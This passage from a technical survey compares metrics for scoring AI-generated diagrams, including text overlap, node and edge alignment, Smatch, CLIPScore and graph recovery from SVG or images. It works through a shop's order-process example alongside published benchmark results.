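| GraphCodeBERT | 0.976 | 0.982 | 0.765 |

Both encoders were trained on source code, and GraphCodeBERT also on data flow. Neither scored the broken copies lower than the working ones.

Nikiema and colleagues recommend replacing cosine similarity with one based on Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, and report improvements of 24–66% for CodeBERT. The change spreads out the scores and separates unrelated programs well, which now score 0.331. But broken copies still score higher on average than working ones, at 0.758 against 0.688.

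### BERTScore on generated diagrams

Logacheva, Hellas and colleagues (2026), in *When Looks Do Not Lie*, used BERTScore on diagrams that language models wrote as DOT code from educational texts. They were studying in-context learning, in which the prompt includes worked examples, and compared three methods:

- Zero-shot: the model gets the text and instructions but no example.
- Text example: the prompt adds an example text with its finished diagram.
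- Discourse example: the model works from an analysis of how the parts of the text relate, such as cause and result, and the example pairs a similar analysis with its diagram.

They applied each method to 25 texts with eight model configurations from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 families, which gave 600 diagrams. They used BERTScore and ROUGE-L to compare the words in each DOT file with the source text. GPT-5.4 acted as a judge and produced two more scores, G-Eval (an overall grade for faithfulness to the source) and "Faithfulness" (the share of claims that were true to the source).

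BERTScore and ROUGE-L correlated highly with each other, and each correlated moderately with G-Eval (p < 0.001). The Faithfulness score correlated only weakly with the other three. The averages for the eight configurations fell in these ranges:

| Method | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | G-Eval | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.24–0.31 | 0.37–0.46 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Text example | 0.30–0.38 | 0.46–0.55 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.98–1.00 |
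| Discourse example | 0.38–0.54 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.99–1.00 |

We can infer little about BERTScore from its weak correlation with Faithfulness, because nearly every diagram got a perfect Faithfulness score. Its high correlation with ROUGE-L suggests that on these diagrams BERTScore mostly measured how much of the source's wording the model had kept, which ROUGE-L measures with less computation.

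Differences between models support this reading. With the discourse example, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.54 on BERTScore and 0.75 on ROUGE-L, while the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, with high reasoning effort, averaged 0.40 and 0.54. Both scored 0.96 on G-Eval. Logacheva and colleagues conclude that the smaller models tended to reproduce the source text in their diagrams. The discourse method may also have had an advantage, because the researchers scored its diagrams against a version of the text that GPT-5.6 Luna had rebuilt from the same analysis used to generate the diagrams.

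These comparisons used no reference diagrams, so they do not show how well BERTScore detects wrong edges. Logacheva and colleagues also rated by hand 150 earlier diagrams, generated by GPT-4o and o3, for logical organisation, connectivity and layout. With GPT-4o, 64% of zero-shot diagrams did well on all three, compared with 40% of those made with the discourse example, the method that had the highest BERTScores in the later test. With o3, the shares were 76% and 80%. Each percentage comes from only 25 diagrams, and neither model was in the later test. Still, the GPT-4o result is a reason not to treat closeness to the source's wording as evidence that a diagram is well connected.

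## Aligning nodes, then scoring the connections

The most common structure-aware method turns both files back into graphs before comparing them, unlike BLEU and BERTScore. It matches generated nodes to reference nodes, then checks whether the edges between matched nodes agree.

### From two files to two scores

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Parse both files into nodes, labels and directed edges. After this, line order, spacing and node identifiers no longer matter.
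2. Compute a similarity from 0 to 1 between every reference label and every generated label.
3. Pair the nodes so that each has at most one partner.
4. Discard pairs whose similarity is below a threshold.
5. Compute node F1 from the remaining pairs and edge F1 from the edges. A generated edge is correct if the reference has an edge in the same direction between the partners of its two ends.

Garg and colleagues scored their Text2Arch diagrams this way. Their program puts labels in lower case, removes extra spaces and computes two similarity scores for each pair: the share of characters in matching stretches of text, and the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both labels. It keeps the higher score and uses a match threshold of 0.5. A pair with a similarity of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the node count instead of 1, but edges are scored as either right or wrong.

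### Greedy pairing and the Hungarian algorithm

The simplest way to pair nodes is greedy: take the most similar pair, set both nodes aside, and repeat. This can go wrong when one label resembles two others. Suppose the reference has the steps "confirm order" and "ship order", and the generated diagram calls them "confirm details" and "ship confirmed order". With invented similarities:

| | confirm details | ship confirmed order |
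|---|---|---|
| confirm order | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ship order | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Greedy pairing first matches the pair with similarity 0.8, which leaves "ship order" to be matched with "confirm details". Both matches are wrong, and their similarities add up to 0.9, compared with 1.3 for the correct pairing.

Checking every possible pairing is impractical. The Text2Arch diagrams have about 15 nodes on average, and two diagrams of 15 nodes allow 1.3 trillion complete pairings. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the pairing with the highest total in a number of operations that grows roughly with the cube of the number of nodes. It works on costs, which here are 1 minus the similarity:

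1. Subtract the smallest cost in each row from that whole row, then do the same for each column. This does not change which pairing is best, because every complete pairing uses exactly one cell from each row and each column.
2. Look for a set of zeros with exactly one in each row and column. If there is one, it is the best pairing.
3. Otherwise, cross out all the zeros with as few rows and columns as possible. Subtract the smallest remaining cost from every cell that is not crossed out, add it to every cell that is crossed out twice, and return to step 2.

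In the example, the costs are 0.4 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.9 and 0.3 in the bottom row. Subtracting the smallest value in each row, and then the smallest remaining value in each column, leaves 0 and 0 in the top row and 0.4 and 0 in the bottom row. The only way to choose one zero from each row and column is to take the top-left and bottom-right zeros, which give the correct pairing.

### The order process with aligned nodes

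For the shop's order process, the method gives these scores if the label comparison accepts the paraphrases:

| Change | Effect on the process | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered lines | None | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed edge | Goods never ship | 1 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased labels | None | 1 | 1 |
| Missing step | Customer gets no message | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Swapped labels | Shop charges before checking stock | 1 | 0 |

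With the edge reversed, three of the four edges in each graph match, so edge F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. With the step missing, all four generated nodes match, but the reference has five, so node F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 5) = 0.89. All three generated edges also match, but the reference has four, so edge F1 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.86.

Swapping the labels leaves node F1 at 1 because every label still matches one in the reference. But when the nodes are paired by label, no edge connects the right two steps. This version's BLEU score was 99.1 out of 100.

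### Smatch

Some older metrics score triples of the form (source, relation, target). The best known is Smatch, which Cai and Knight (2013) developed for Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation for representing a sentence's meaning as a graph. *Evaluation of Finetuned LLMs in AMR Parsing* (2025) still uses Smatch as its primary metric.

In AMR, "the boy wants to go" becomes six triples. Three identify a as an instance of wanting, b as a boy and c as an instance of going. The other three record that b is the one who wants, c is the thing wanted and b is the one who goes. "The boy wants the football" becomes five triples with variables x, y and z. Because variable names are arbitrary, Smatch looks for the one-to-one mapping between the two sets of variables that gives the highest F1. Mapping x to a, y to b and z to c makes four triples agree. With the first sentence as the reference,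 precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and F1 is 0.73. The next best of the six possible mappings gives an F1 of 0.36.

Finding the best mapping is much harder than pairing labels, because the value of one pair depends on the others. Cai and Knight proved that the problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always finds the best answer. They use hill-climbing, which starts from some mapping and repeatedly makes the change that raises the score most, either moving one variable to a free partner or swapping the partners of two variables, until no change helps. Because the search can stop at a mapping that isn't the best, the program also restarts from random mappings. On 200 pairs of graphs, a single random start reached the best score in 66.5% of cases. Starting with variables that share a concept and adding four random restarts reached it every time, in 28 seconds compared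 with 50 for an exact solver.

Smatch can be applied to the order process by turning each label and each edge into a triple, for a total of nine. In the version with swapped labels, pairing the nodes by label would match five triples but no edges. Smatch instead pairs the nodes so that all four edges match and two labels don't, which gives seven matching triples out of nine and a score of 0.78. In effect, it counts two wrong labels in an otherwise correct graph, while edge F1 counts four wrong edges. Both descriptions are accurate, but a score of 0.78 does little to show that the shop now charges customers before checking its stock.

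*AMR Normalization for Fairer Evaluation* (2019) points out that Smatch also gives a triple no credit unless its relation and value are both right, and that two equivalent ways of writing the same meaning can get different scores. The paper proposes rewriting both graphs in a standard form before scoring them. *SMATCH++* (2023) generalises the metric so that a triple can match partially.

Other AMR metrics avoid the search for a mapping. *Better Smatch = Better Parser?* (2022) describes one, SEMA, which is much faster because it replaces the variables with their concept labels. But simplifying the graph can lose information. SemBLEU applies a version of BLEU to paths through a simplified graph, and Opitz and colleagues give an example of two graphs that it treats as equivalent even though their roles have different fillers.

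### G-BERTScore

In *ExplaGraphs*, Saha, Yadav and colleagues (2021) asked models to draw a graph explaining why an argument supports or opposes a belief, such as "factory farming should be banned". One edge in such a graph might be (necessary; not desires; banned). To allow for different wording, their metric, G-BERTScore, treats each edge as a short sentence and computes BERTScore between every reference edge and every generated edge. It then finds the best one-to-one assignment of edges and calculates precision, recall and F1 from the total score of the matched edges.

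G-BERTScore aligns edges rather than nodes, so a node can have one partner in one edge and a different partner in the next. It also inherits BERTScore's weakness with word order, because a reversed edge contains the same words as the original. The table below writes each edge of the order process as a sentence such as "check stock next charge card" and uses the same invented cosines as before, without context:

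| Change | Edge F1 | Smatch | G-BERTScore without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed edge | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Paraphrased labels | 1 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Missing step | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Swapped labels | 0 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The correct paraphrase scores only slightly above the version with no correct edge. Context would somewhat lower the score for reversed edges, probably more than it would in a whole file, because the sentences are short.

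Results on ExplaGraphs suggest that this weakness matters in practice. When Saha and colleagues treated human-written graphs as predictions, they scored 71.1, while the best model's graphs scored 50.0. Human checkers accepted 80.3% of the human graphs but only 12.5% of the model's. Even the gap in scores may have little to do with G-BERTScore, because graphs first had to pass checks for the right stance and a valid structure, and about 91% of the human graphs passed compared with 62.5% of the model's. If the graphs that failed counted as zero, those that passed averaged about 78 for people and 80 for the model. Yet the checkers accepted 88% of the human graphs that passed and only 20% of the model's.

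G-BERTScore can still be more useful than cruder scores. *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation* (2023) tried four metrics as a training reward on the same task, and G-BERTScore worked better than graph edit distance and the graph versions of BLEU and ROUGE.

The choice among these metrics can change which system scores higher. *Can LLMs be Good Graph Judge for Knowledge Graph Construction?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares programs that extract facts from text as triples. On a set of Wikipedia passages, KGGen scored slightly higher than iText2KG on G-BERTScore (0.500 to 0.494) but lower on G-BLEU (0.315 to 0.350), which compares the same triples by word overlap. KGGen groups related names together, which may change the wording more than the meaning.

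### Text and graph scores on the same diagrams

The 99 hand-coded Text2Arch diagrams provide the most direct comparison of text scores with aligned graph scores. The annotators agreed on 98% of nodes and 96% of edges. Garg and colleagues tested three small models twice: once with five worked examples in the prompt, and once after fine-tuning, which is further training on the dataset. Out of 100, the results on the hand-labelled diagrams were:

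| System | ROUGE-L | CodeBLEU | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 16.3 | 63.0 | 46.2 |
| DiagramAgent | 49.1 | 40.9 | 54.3 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, examples | 37.3 | 23.1 | 54.1 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 30.9 | 46.0 | 27.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2 7B, examples | 30.1 | 22.0 | 48.9 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | 40.9 | 46.3 | 40.2 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B, examples | 36.9 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 20.4 |
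| DeepSeek 7B, fine-tuned | 55.2 | 49.3 | 69.4 | 49.1 |

GPT-4o is last on both text scores and second on both graph scores. Fine-tuning doubled Llama's CodeBLEU but halved its edge F1, and Qwen2 shows the same pattern. Fine-tuning improved the connections only for DeepSeek, but an evaluator using only CodeBLEU would have concluded that it greatly improved all three models.

Broken files may explain part of Llama's result. Only 40% of the fine-tuned model's outputs compiled, mainly because they were cut short, and a program cannot reliably recover a graph from an incomplete file. Broken files cannot explain Qwen2's result, since 96% of its outputs compiled. People preferred the fine-tuned DeepSeek model's diagrams to DiagramAgent's in 71.6% of paired comparisons. Both kinds of score also favour DeepSeek over DiagramAgent, so this preference does not show which kind to trust.

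On the 7,043 test diagrams, the fine-tuned DeepSeek model led on all four text scores, while GPT-4o had the higher edge F1, at 44.6 against 38.0. The references for these diagrams are less reliable than the hand-written ones. GPT-4o produced them by correcting automatically extracted code, and its corrections had an edge F1 of only 51.7 against the hand-written code. F1 is the same whichever graph is the reference, so a model that drew every test diagram perfectly might score only about 52. GPT-4o may also have an advantage because it helped write the references.

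### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or secure. Its nodes are claims, strategies and pieces of evidence, and its edges show which nodes support which others. An argument that links a claim to the wrong evidence fails even if every statement in it is well written.

Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to write assurance cases from templates. They compared the text of each case's elements with human-written cases using a character-level match, BLEU and cosine similarity, but did not score the links. For a drone collision-avoidance system, GPT-4o reached a BLEU of 0.73 and a cosine similarity of 0.92 when its prompt included every kind of supporting information. The template in the prompt already contained much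 of the wording, which probably raised these scores.

Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, added the missing comparison of structure. They paired human and generated nodes one to one so as to maximise total text similarity, then compared the edges between paired nodes. They did this for the cases from Odu and colleagues and for a smaller collection from Sivakumar and colleagues:

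| Source of the cases | Mean cosine | Node recall | Edge precision | Edge recall | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 0.042 | 0.990 | 0.197 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Odu and colleagues | 0.105 | 0.753 | 0.489 | 0.529 | 0.503 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the generated cases capture content more reliably than structure. There are several reasons to be cautious about this.

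The published data contained only the text of the generated elements, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add the links afterwards. The edge scores therefore measure that step as well as the original cases. There are also very few human cases, two in one collection and five in the other.

Node recall may mostly reflect how many nodes each case has. The printed definition has no similarity threshold, so the method would pair as many nodes as it can, however different their text. In the Sivakumar collection, the generated cases average 16.15 nodes and the human ones 11.5, so nearly every human node would be matched. In the other collection, the generated cases average 17.14 nodes and the human ones 24.2, which would give a recall of about 0.71, close to the reported 0.753. The very low cosines also suggest that many paired nodes have little in common. If so, the low edge scores may come from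 bad pairing as much as from bad structure.

The printed formulas for precision and recall both divide by the number of generated edges between paired nodes, which would make the two scores equal. The reported values differ, so the recall formula is probably a misprint and should divide by the number of human edges.

### Where alignment goes wrong

The threshold can change the score of a correct diagram. For the paraphrased order process, the character similarity that Garg and colleagues use is 0.59 for "receive order" and "take the order", and 0.58 for "charge card" and "bill the card". But "notify customer" is closer to "verify inventory" (0.45) than to "inform the buyer" (0.39), because "notify" and "verify" end in the same letters. The Hungarian algorithm chooses that wrong pair and two others. At a threshold of 0.5, only the two correct pairs remain. Weighted node F1 is 0.24, and edge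 F1 is undefined (zero divided by zero) because no edge joins two matched steps. At 0.3, all five pairs remain and edge F1 is 0.

Embeddings would handle these synonyms better, though they may also pair a step with its opposite. Later tests with controlled damage measure how much paraphrasing lowers the score.

Garg and colleagues tested five thresholds on their fine-tuned models. Edge F1 was:

| Threshold | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
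|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 37.0 |
| 0.3 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 36.3 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 35.3 |
| 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 22.9 |

They describe the ranking as stable. DeepSeek leads at every threshold, but Llama is ahead of Qwen2 at 0.1 and behind it from 0.3 upwards. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which avoids choosing a single threshold by combining results from many.

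Merged and split steps are hard to score because the program can match each node to only one other. Suppose a model combines two steps of the order process into "check stock and charge card", which leads to both "notify customer" and "ship order". If the program pairs the combined step with "check stock", two edges match and edge F1 is 0.57. If it pairs the step with "charge card", one edge matches and edge F1 is 0.29. The two original labels are equally long and the combined label contains both, so their similarities to it are tied at 0.58 and the score depends on how the program breaks the tie. Path-based scoring, which checks whether one step leads to another by any route, is less sensitive to such changes.

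Duplicate labels create the same uncertainty even in a perfect diagram. If the shop also notifies the customer after shipping, the process has two steps called "notify customer" and five edges. A program that compares only labels may pair each of these steps with the wrong copy, which would reduce edge F1 from 1 to 0.6. Smatch avoids this if its search finds the best mapping, because the correct pairing matches more edges. Duplicates can also be errors. Odu and colleagues found that the models sometimes repeated a goal with the same identifier and description.

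Finally, some edge scores ignore every edge that touches an unmatched node, which can inflate the score of an output that matched very little. A diagram containing only "receive order" and "check stock", with the correct arrow between them, has an edge F1 of 0.40 when all four reference edges count. If only edges between matched nodes count, it scores 1, and so does the version that leaves out "notify customer". Counting every edge avoids this. If a score leaves some edges out, readers need to see node recall next to it.

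Ikhwantri and Marijan define edge scores in this lenient way, as do Garg and colleagues, although the Text2Arch program may be stricter than its formula. As the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.7, DeepSeek's edge precision rises from 42.6 to 47.4 while its edge recall falls from 34.3 to 28.3. The formula treats the two graphs alike, so removing weak pairs should affect precision and recall similarly. If the program counted all the reference edges, we would expect only recall to fall.

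## Diagrams delivered as drawings or pictures

The metrics described so far start from a file that lists its edges. Many models deliver a drawing instead, either as code (SVG, the web's standard format for line graphics, or TikZ) or as an image made of pixels. A program then has to recover a graph from the drawing before it can score the connections. Part of the order process might look like this in SVG:

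```
<rect x="40" y="120" width="120" height="44"/>
<text x="60" y="138" font-size="14">check</text>
<text x="60" y="154" font-size="14">stock</text>
<line x1="100" y1="164" x2="100" y2="220" marker-end="url(#arrow)"/>
```

The label "check stock" is split between two text elements. The file gives coordinates for the arrow's two ends but doesn't identify the steps it joins. A pixel image is harder still, because a program must first find the text and the lines.

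### CLIPScore

One shortcut is to compare whole images and skip the graph. CLIP is a neural network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It converts pictures and texts into vectors, and a picture's vector should be close to that of a fitting caption. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used it to grade captions of photographs:

- CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

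Here c is the caption's vector and v is the picture's. The cosines rarely exceed 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches the scale. The score needs no reference caption, yet on a set of expert-rated photo captions it matched the experts' ratings slightly better than the best earlier metric that used references. A version of CLIPScore that also uses references did better still.

For diagrams, researchers keep the caption fixed and score the picture. In *DiagrammerGPT*, Zala, Lin and colleagues (2023) computed two scores, one comparing the generated diagram with the reference caption and the other comparing it with the reference diagram.

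Small text is one problem, because the CLIP model that Hessel and colleagues used takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. A label in 14-pixel type on a drawing 1,000 pixels wide shrinks to about 3 pixels high.

CLIP is also much better at detecting wrong objects than wrong relations. Hessel and colleagues tested it on a dataset of captions with one noun phrase changed, such as "bicycle" to "motorcycle", and CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87% of the time. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) instead swapped the attributes of two objects, so that "an orange square and a blue triangle" became "a blue square and an orange triangle". On three sets of synthetic images, CLIP scored the right caption higher 50–56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

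The vectors do contain the missing information, but the cosine between them doesn't use it. On one of the three sets, a simple classifier could identify an object's colour with 96% accuracy from the picture's vector and 100% from the caption's. These tests involved attributes such as colour rather than arrows, but swapping two labels in the order process is a similar kind of error.

### Comparing captions of the diagrams

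Another shortcut is to have a model describe both diagrams in words and then apply a text metric. *SciDoc2Diagrammer-MAF* (Mondal, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this for a system that draws diagrams from research papers. GPT-4V captioned each generated diagram and its human-made reference, and the captions were compared using BERTScore and ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words. The paper also used CLIPScore to compare the reference picture with the generated diagram's caption.

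A caption-based score can only reflect what the caption includes. Mondal and colleagues inspected 50 generated diagrams and found faults in flowcharts including missing arrows, missing steps and steps in the wrong order. A caption such as "a flowchart of an online order, from receipt to shipping" fits both a correct flowchart and one with a reversed edge. Mondal and colleagues considered these metrics too coarse to use alone, and also had people and GPT-4V rate completeness, faithfulness and layout.

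In results from Zala and colleagues, BERTScore on the captions ranged from 86.9 to 89.4 across six systems. The same systems ranged from 31.0 to 71.2 on VPEval, which uses a vision-language model to check a picture's objects, counts, text labels and relationships. A fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, scored 88.5 on the captions, within a point of the best system, but zero for text labels. Part of the narrow caption range arises because raw BERTScores tend to cluster near the top of the scale.

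### Recovering a graph from SVG

Liang and You (2025), in *DiagramEval*, score the connections directly. They recover a graph from each SVG drawing in three steps:

1. Group the text. A program joins two text elements into one node if their vertical positions differ by less than 1.5 times the font size and their horizontal extents overlap enough. In the SVG lines above, "check" and "stock" are 16 pixels apart and the limit is 21, so they form one label.
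2. Correct the list of nodes. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small vision-language model, receives the rendered image and the draft list. It merges fragments, adds icons and repeated labels that the program missed, and removes items such as bare numbers and explanatory notes.
3. Find the edges. The same model receives the image and the corrected list, and returns every pair of nodes that a directed connection joins.

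Liang and You apply these steps to both the generated diagram and the reference, then match nodes by text similarity and compute node F1 as usual.

For the connections, they replace edge F1 with path alignment. For each ordered pair of matched nodes, it checks whether a reader could get from the first to the second by following arrows. Their reason is that models often skip a minor step, drawing an arrow straight from a to c where the original goes from a to b to c. If P_gen and P_ref are the sets of reachable pairs in the two graphs, then:

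- path F1 = 2 × (number of pairs in both sets) / (pairs in P_gen + pairs in P_ref)

The order process has eight reachable pairs. "Receive order" leads to all four other steps, "check stock" leads to three, and "charge card" leads to "ship order". If the edge between "check stock" and "charge card" is reversed, the diagram has six pairs, four of which are in the reference. Path F1 is therefore 2 × 4 / (6 + 8) = 0.57.

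The table adds three other versions. In the last, the model left out "charge card" and drew an arrow straight from "check stock" to "ship order".

| Change | Reference pairs | Generated pairs | Shared pairs | Path F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed edge | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Swapped labels | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Missing step ("notify customer") | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.86 |
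| Skipped step ("charge card") | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Path F1 penalizes the reversed edge more than edge F1 does, because one arrow near the start of a process affects many routes. It penalizes the swapped labels much less. The shop still receives the order first, and both swapped steps still come before shipping, so six of the eight pairs still match. The missing step doesn't lower path F1, because path alignment includes only matched nodes.

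The result for the skipped step is surprising because path alignment is meant to tolerate this change. Liang and You's definition removes unmatched nodes from both graphs before looking for paths. Removing "charge card" from the reference also removes the only path from "check stock" to "ship order", so the generated diagram's direct edge between them counts as an error. The score would rise to 1 if the metric looked for paths in the full reference graph and only then restricted the comparison to matched nodes.

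Path F1 also doesn't measure the order of steps within a loop. If five steps form a ring, each step can reach every other, whatever their order, so a diagram with the ring running backwards would have a path F1 of 1.

### DiagramEval's results

Liang and You collected 361 diagrams from papers accepted at CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, because the papers came out after the tested models' training data ended. Three models wrote SVG code from each paper's text, the original caption and a machine-written description of the layout. The average scores were:

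| Model | Nodes per diagram | Node precision | Node recall | Node F1 | Path F1 | CLIPScore (text) | CLIPScore (image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.7 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.7 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Reporting precision and recall separately shows a difference between the models that F1 scores obscure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew three times as many nodes as Llama 4 Maverick, so it recovered more of the reference but also added more that wasn't in it. Llama ranked first on the text version of CLIPScore and last on path F1.

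To compare the metrics with human judgement, two machine learning researchers rated 50 of Gemini's diagrams against the originals. They were asked whether the two diagrams expressed the same logic, and could answer good (1), fair (0.5) or bad (0). The average rating was 0.33, and nearly half the results were 0. The correlations with these ratings were:

| Metric | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Node F1 | 0.43 |
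| Path F1 | 0.41 |
| CLIPScore (text) | 0.11 |
| CLIPScore (image) | 0.08 |

The graph scores are more promising than CLIPScore, but with only 50 diagrams, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.43 runs from about 0.17 to 0.63. Path F1 did no better than node F1, even though the question was about logic. The experiment therefore supports recovering a graph, but doesn't show that comparing paths adds anything to comparing labels.

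Individual cases show more clearly what CLIPScore misses. One generated diagram contained all the text in the layout description but had no clear flow between the parts. It scored 1 on text CLIPScore and 0 on path F1. Another diagram had the correct flow but a different layout and icons, and scored 0.26 on CLIPScore and 1 on path F1. Liang and You also report that changing a diagram's layout from vertical to horizontal can partly offset the fall in CLIPScore caused by deleting all its connections.

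### Recovering a graph from pixels

*SciFlow-Bench* applies the same idea to finished images, so it can also test image generators that write no code. It contains 500 figures from research papers published in 2025. For each paper, a language model turns the method description into a prompt listing the components and their relations, and every tested model draws from that prompt.

A group of AI agents then recovers a graph from the image. Separate agents identify the layout's overall direction, find the shapes and read the text. Another merges their findings into a list of nodes. The next agent writes the connections as Mermaid code, with instructions to include only what is visible, and the last one turns the code into a graph. The same agents produce the reference graph from the paper's own figure.

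The comparison allows for differences in wording and detail. A reference node counts as recovered if the embedding of at least one generated node's description is similar enough. The matching isn't one-to-one, so the score doesn't drop if the agents detect a node twice. A generated edge is correct if its two ends match reference nodes and the reference has a directed path from the first to the second. The arrow from "check stock" straight to "ship order" is therefore correct, although Liang and You's definition penalises it. With the labels swapped, two of the four edges count as correct.

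The graph score is 40% node F1 and 60% edge F1. For the order process with the reversed edge, it would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. The overall score combines the graph score with a text score for following the prompt and an image score, which includes a CLIP comparison. The averages were:

| System | Graph | Text | Image | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writing DOT, drawn by Graphviz | 0.091 | 0.359 | 0.463 | 0.283 |
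| SDXL | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.271 | 0.087 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.017 | 0.003 | 0.287 | 0.094 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.081 | 0.243 | 0.411 | 0.229 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.106 | 0.315 | 0.458 | 0.274 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.116 | 0.347 | 0.535 | 0.311 |

The diffusion image generators SDXL and PixArt-Σ produced pictures that looked somewhat like the target but had almost no recoverable structure. The benchmark paper presents this gap as evidence that visual quality is a poor guide to structural correctness.

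However, arrows can't be the main reason for the low graph scores. Node F1 has a 40% weight in the score, so Gemini 3 Pro Image's average of 0.116 means that its average node F1 was at most 0.29. Most of its nodes had no counterpart in the reference. One likely reason is that the prompt comes from the paper's text, which doesn't specify which components the researchers chose to draw or what they called them. A good diagram of the same method could therefore score badly.

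Gemini 3 Pro Image also scored higher on the most complex figures (0.135) than on the easiest (0.079). The benchmark paper attributes this to the richer descriptions that come with complex figures. The matching rule may also contribute, since a larger reference graph has more nodes to match and more paths between them.

### Rule checks on TikZ code

Some errors can be detected without a reference. *DiagramIR* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) checks geometry diagrams that an AI assistant drew for mathematics teachers. A language model first translates the TikZ code into an intermediate form, a structured list of shapes, lines, arcs and labels with their coordinates. Ordinary code then applies six checks to the list.

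The check on labelled lengths, for example, assigns each number to a nearby line. For each pair of lines with measured lengths m₁ and m₂ and labels v₁ and v₂, it compares m₁ × v₂ with m₂ × v₁. If sides labelled 3 and 4 measure 3 cm and 6 cm, the products are 12 and 18, so the check fails. Another check fails if any shape or label extends more than 2 points beyond the frame.

Kumar and colleagues compared the checks with human ratings of 386 diagrams. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With GPT-5 as the translator, the checks averaged 0.56. GPT-5 judging the code and image directly averaged 0.50. The results for each check were:

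| Check | Rules | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled angles match the drawing | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Labelled lengths and areas are in proportion | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Labels belong to the right elements | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Diagram is fully in frame | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Elements are large enough to read | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| No harmful overlap | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The rules' advantage comes entirely from the three checks on layout. The judge agreed better with people on angles, proportions and labels, which are closer to the diagram's meaning. With the same model, the rules usually cost more than the judge. Checking the whole dataset with GPT-5 cost $10.29 using the rules and $4.85 using the judge. But with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the translator, the rules averaged 0.48 and cost $0.47, nearly matching GPT-5 as a judge at about a tenth of the price.

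The score for labels also overstates agreement. Raters could answer "not applicable", and 155 of the diagrams had no labels, so part of the agreement is about whether there were any labels. People found misplaced labels in 40 diagrams, and the rules caught only 11 of these. Among the diagrams with labels, kappa calculated from the published counts is about 0.35.

Rule checks complement comparison with a reference but can't replace it, because a neat drawing of the order process with a reversed edge would pass all six.

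### Extraction errors count against the generator

All three methods use a model, the extractor, to read the drawing, and the extractor's mistakes lower the score of the model that made the drawing. Suppose a model draws the order process perfectly but the extractor misses the arrow from "check stock" to "charge card". Four of the eight reachable pairs disappear, and path F1 falls to 0.67. If the extractor instead misses the arrow to "notify customer", path F1 is 0.86.

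Liang and You tested their extractor by choosing one extracted edge at random from each diagram and asking two researchers whether the diagram contained it. The edge was present in about 86% of the reference diagrams and 90% of the generated ones. If errors are independent, an extracted path of three edges from a reference diagram is correct only about 64% of the time. The extractor's prompt may cause some of the false edges, because it includes an instruction that every element should have at least one connection.

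The test did not measure recall. The extractor found no edges in 61 of the 361 generated diagrams. Liang and You attribute this to the diagrams' low quality, but some of these diagrams may contain visible arrows that the extractor missed. Checking this would require a human count of the arrows.

*SciFlow-Bench* measures both precision and recall against graphs that people checked or made:

| Source of the images | Images | Node F1 | Edge precision | Edge recall | Edge F1 |
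|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 100 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Graphviz | 30 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-Image | 30 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 30 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

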